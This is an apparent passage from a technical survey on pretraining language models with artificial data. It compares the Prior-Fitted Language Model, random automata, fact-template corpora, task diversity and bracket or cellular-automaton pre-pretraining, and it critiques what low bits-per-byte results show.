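The Prior-Fitted Language Model, which Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich presented in October 2026, extends prior-data fitted networks from tables to byte sequences. Each training sequence comes from a new random program with 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. A node computes its new value from two to eight nodes, using a random equation (such as a polynomial, a decision tree or a small neural network) and a little noise. The signs of the first eight nodes form one byte of output, while their exact values and any other nodes stay hidden and act as memory. Some nodes update only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64, which creates longer-range dependence.

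The task is the program, which stays the same throughout the sequence. The network has 295 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion bytes of this data, in sequences whose length grew from about a thousand bytes to about a million.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared the artificial data with Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured how unpredictable single bytes are, how well the data compresses, how steeply the frequencies of byte pairs fall off, and how many different bytes are used. They also tested four simpler generators, including random hidden Markov models. Only the output of the random programs overlapped with the Wikipedias on all four measures. Three of the simpler generators used all 256 byte values about equally often, and the fourth had uneven frequencies but no dependence between neighbouring bytes.

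The comparison over longer contexts is less convincing. For both kinds of data, uncertainty about the next byte fell from about 5 bits without context to under 1 bit given the previous seven bytes. But each sample had only 4,096 bytes, so few eight-byte strings occur twice. If the estimates come from counts within each sample, the values for the eight context lengths (zero to seven bytes) can't add up to more than about 12 bits, so any source that starts at 5 bits would end at about 1 bit or less.

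A more basic problem is that the settings that best matched the Wikipedias were not the ones Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used for training. They chose the training settings by how well they transferred to natural language, so the choice of prior depended on real text even though the network's weights never adjusted to it. The closest statistical match was apparently not the best prior for predicting text.

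### What do low bits per byte show?

With its weights fixed, the network predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time. Its average log loss started at 8 bits per byte, the loss from guessing uniformly, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, depending on the language. Part of the variation comes from encoding. An English letter takes about one byte and a Chinese character three, so a loss of 1 bit per byte is about 1 bit per character in English and 3 in Chinese.

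This is strong evidence that a network trained only on artificial data can learn many regularities of a real language from its prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the network infers tasks, because the loss on most bytes depends on spelling and common phrases. If one byte in a thousand depends on identifying the right task, and getting the task wrong adds 8 bits to the loss on that byte, the average loss rises by only 0.008 bits per byte.

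The model's results on prime numbers show how a low loss can be misleading. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave it a sequence that marks whether each whole number is prime. After a million numbers, its loss was 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are at that point. But a predictor that also ruled out even numbers would score about 0.30, and one that ruled out multiples of three as well would score about 0.25. The model may therefore have learned little more than that large even numbers aren't prime. It did much better on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which is determined by the binary digits of each position and has no simple correlations, reaching a loss of 0.04 bits.

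Other tests used ordinary numerals. When counting upwards, the network got steps without a carry right by the time the numbers reached three digits, steps with one carry by four digits, and steps that carried across several nines by five digits. After 8,192 examples, it identified the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy at judging whether a sum exceeded a third number fell similarly, from 93% to 62%, as the sum and the third number got closer.

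By comparison, GPT-J answered most of Razeghi and colleagues' addition problems exactly after two examples. The problems were different, but GPT-J used far fewer examples. A model trained on text has already seen addition in its training data and only has to recognize it, while the Prior-Fitted Language Model has to learn from the prompt what the digits mean.

The network also needed fewer bits per byte than standard compressors on source code, molecules, proteins, DNA, piano music and speech. It beat the best simpler method by margins ranging from about 2.5% on DNA to 15% on source code and speech. On most of these data, that method was PPMd, which predicts each byte from what followed the same recent bytes earlier in the file. PPMd comes fairly close without inferring anything like a task, which is another reason not to treat good compression as evidence of task inference.

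Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that, even after a million bytes (about 200,000 English words), their network predicts Wikipedia worse than modern language models. A model trained on text has also learned the language before the prompt begins, so it can use the whole prompt to infer the task.

Other researchers have started from even broader priors. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training on randomly generated data with computational structure produces in-context learning that improves with scale, and that the trained models then learn real data faster. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator model proposes programs for a universal computer and a learner model predicts their output. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of what the learner can learn. Neither model trains on natural data, but loss on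 natural data still falls predictably with the amount of computation. Because the generator keeps adapting, there is no fixed prior to compare the learner's predictions with.

### Learning random automata from a prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler source in *In-Context Language Learning*, which makes it easier to see how a network solves the task. They generated random finite automata, machines that move between states and emit a symbol with each move. Each automaton had up to 12 states, with one to four equally likely moves from each state. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the network had to predict each next symbol. The test automata were all new, so the network couldn't succeed by recognizing one from training.

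The study compared ten architectures: transformers, two variants with linear attention, four recurrent networks and three convolutional ones. Transformers did clearly better than the rest. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training data. No architecture did well with a single layer. The architectures had differed much less on a common test of recall, in which the network looks up a symbol's partner from earlier in the prompt.

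Akyürek and colleagues then examined the internals of an eight-layer transformer. Two early layers passed along information about the preceding symbols. A later layer searched the prompt for earlier occurrences of the last two symbols and attended to the symbol that followed each one. The researchers call these components *n-gram heads*, after n-gram models, which predict the next symbol by counting what followed the same recent symbols before. The heads did not seem to track the automaton's state.

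The network's forecasts also resembled those of n-gram models. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), a 12-layer transformer's forecasts were on average 0.21 away from those of a model that uses the last two symbols and 0.36 away from those of the true automaton. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a model that learns to weight n-gram frequencies of different lengths. These figures cover only the first 100 symbols, when an ideal reader would still be unsure about the automaton, so the distance from the truth doesn't show that the network failed at Bayesian inference. A well-chosen mixture of n-gram frequencies might closely approximate the posterior predictive, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute the posterior predictive exactly and check.

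The most useful result for real text came from building n-gram heads into other networks by hand. This brought two weaker architectures up to about the transformer's level on the automata. Akyürek and colleagues then trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better:

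| Architecture | Standard | With n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet (linear attention) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA (recurrent) | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

For GLA, heads that matched only a single previous token reduced perplexity by just 0.7%. A mechanism discovered on artificial languages helped on real text, even for transformers, which can in principle learn it themselves. This shows that continuing earlier patterns is useful in text, as the experiments on parallel structures also suggested, but it doesn't show that the tasks in text resemble random automata.

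### Facts in new contexts

With automata, the prompt contains everything a network needs. Predicting natural text also requires knowledge from training, such as where someone was born. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, combined the two. They made ten templates, usually random Markov chains over three filler tokens, and 100 facts, each a fixed pair of tokens. They generated each 50-token training sequence from one template and inserted the two tokens of a fact at set positions. The network had to infer the template from the first half of the sequence and recall the fact from its weights.

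The experiment varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared, from 10% to 90%, while keeping the overall frequency of facts and templates roughly constant. All the networks eventually recalled facts perfectly in the fact-template combinations used in training. When the templates put facts in different positions, networks whose facts had appeared in only one or two templates often failed on new combinations, even after long training. When the positions were always the same, low diversity delayed recall only slightly, but predictions of the filler tokens became worse.

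After 3,000 training steps, facts that had appeared in an intermediate number of templates transferred best. By 16,000 steps, the networks trained with high template diversity had caught up.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain these failures. Behnia and colleagues point out that a solution that generalizes minimizes the training loss at every level of diversity. When they copied parts of a network trained on diverse data into a new network, the new network could learn to generalize from the less diverse data. Correct token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) were enough to fix predictions of the filler tokens and the positions of facts. Recalling facts in new templates also required the output layer from the network trained on diverse data.

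The most important factor in this corpus was therefore how many of the combinations of facts and templates occurred, which a count of facts and templates would not show. All the facts were equally common, and Behnia and colleagues leave long-tailed and noisy data to future work.

### How many tasks, or which ones?

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, varied the number of tasks more directly. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition or finding the next number, or about permutations (orderings of a list). Each sequence named its task, so the networks had no hidden rule to infer. Training always lasted 20,000 steps, so adding tasks left less training on each.

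When the transformers were trained on more tasks, their activations held more information about properties they hadn't been trained on. A linear readout explained 20% of the variance in these properties for transformers trained on one number task and 37% for those trained on 16. For permutations, the figure rose from 21% to 30%, but even an untrained network reached 21.5%.

Transfer depended on which tasks the network had seen. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the number transformers on 20 examples of subtracting one:

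| Tasks in pretraining | Accuracy at subtracting one |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4, without adding one | 0.3% |
| 8, including adding one | 72% |
| The same 8 with adding one removed | 17% |
| 16, including adding one | 21% |
| The same 16, trained for twice as long | 36% |

Adding one is closely related to subtracting one, and including it mattered far more than the total number of tasks. However, the 72% and 17% estimates have standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, and removing a task also meant more training on the others. The same eight tasks helped much less with other new tasks, such as modular addition (8%) and sorting (0%).

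On permutation tasks that never occurred in training, networks that had seen 16 tasks scored 17% without fine-tuning, below the 33% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. These results support measuring how related tasks are instead of just counting them. But because all the transfer involved changing the weights, they provide little evidence about how task diversity affects learning from a prompt.

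### Artificial data before text

Developers can also train a network on artificial data before text. In the largest experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets. It then reached the same loss as a model trained only on text while using 33% fewer tokens in total. Training first on random strings made the later loss worse, and bracket training became harmful if it went on too long.

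This result has not replicated consistently. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages with several bracket languages and two tokenizers, running each combination with three random seeds. For the smallest models on English, seven of eight combinations helped with all three seeds. For the other five languages, only 13 of 40 did, while six made the model worse with every seed and the rest gave mixed results. One bracket language helped consistently in all six languages, but only with one of the two tokenizers.

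Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, generated training data from simple operations such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. Adding this data, in amounts equal to 0.1–0.3% of the main corpus, consistently lowered the loss in later training. Models reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, though one of these results required slightly more artificial data. In separate tests on two-layer networks, training first on bracket sequences raised accuracy at retrieving an item from the prompt from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit on such tests, so the benefit came from the structure of the data and not just from token frequencies.

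*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data that comes closer to a prior over tasks. Each sequence shows a grid of cells changing over time according to a new random rule for updating each cell from its neighbourhood. To predict the next grid, the network has to infer the rule from the earlier grids. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data typically lowered later perplexity by 4–6% on web text, mathematics and code. It also worked better than training first on brackets, or even on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest run had 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text, so the benefit isn't limited to very small experiments.

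Lee and colleagues found many more attention heads that match earlier patterns in networks trained on the grids than in untrained ones. Simpler rules worked best when the later data was code, and more complex rules worked best when it was web text. Most of the benefit for web text came from the attention layers, and keeping the other layers made results worse. Jiang and colleagues found roughly the opposite for natural language, so it is still unclear what the networks transfer.

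All these experiments train on text after the artificial data, so the corpus prior at the end is the one in the text. Because the theoretical optimum doesn't change, the artificial data must affect which solution the network finds or how quickly it finds it. A lower loss therefore can't show that the tasks in the artificial data resemble those on the web. Training on brackets sometimes helps even though they contain no varying task. A control trained on grids that all follow one rule would show how much of the benefit comes from having to infer a new rule each time.

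### How the languages compare

In this table, "persistence" means how long a hidden task lasts, and "long tail" refers to the frequencies of tasks, not tokens.

| Language | Tasks | Persistence | Composition | Long tail | Evidence from real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' GINC | 5 concepts | Whole document | Entities combined with properties | No | Weak support from GPT-3 |
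| Hahn and Goyal's programs | New program per document | Whole document | Loops, variables and functions | Longer programs are rarer | Artificial prompts only |
| Random programs of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich | New program per sequence | Up to a million bytes | Six types of equation | No recurring tasks | Predicts Wikipedia in context |
| Automata of Akyürek and colleagues | New automaton per prompt | Whole prompt | None | No | N-gram heads lower perplexity by 2.6–6.7% |
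| Templates and facts of Behnia and colleagues | 10 templates, 100 facts | Whole sequence | Facts placed in templates | No | Not tested |
| Mathematical worlds of Meng and colleagues | 1 to 16 named tasks | No hidden task | Related operations | No | Not tested |
| Brackets of Hu and colleagues | One fixed rule | No varying task | Nested and crossing pairs | No | Saves up to 33% of tokens, but not reliably |
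| Grids of Lee and colleagues | New rule per sequence | Whole sequence | None by design | No recurring tasks | Usually 4–6% lower perplexity |

In these languages, tasks either come from a short list or almost never recur, and no sequence changes task partway through. Web text seems to combine recurring tasks with new ones, often within a single document. A closer imitation could draw tasks from a Pitman–Yor process, build new ones from shared operations and switch between them at a known rate. Researchers could then vary one setting at a time and see whether predictions about real models improve. They would still have to estimate the settings for real text, and a good match in bits per byte wouldn't provide those estimates.
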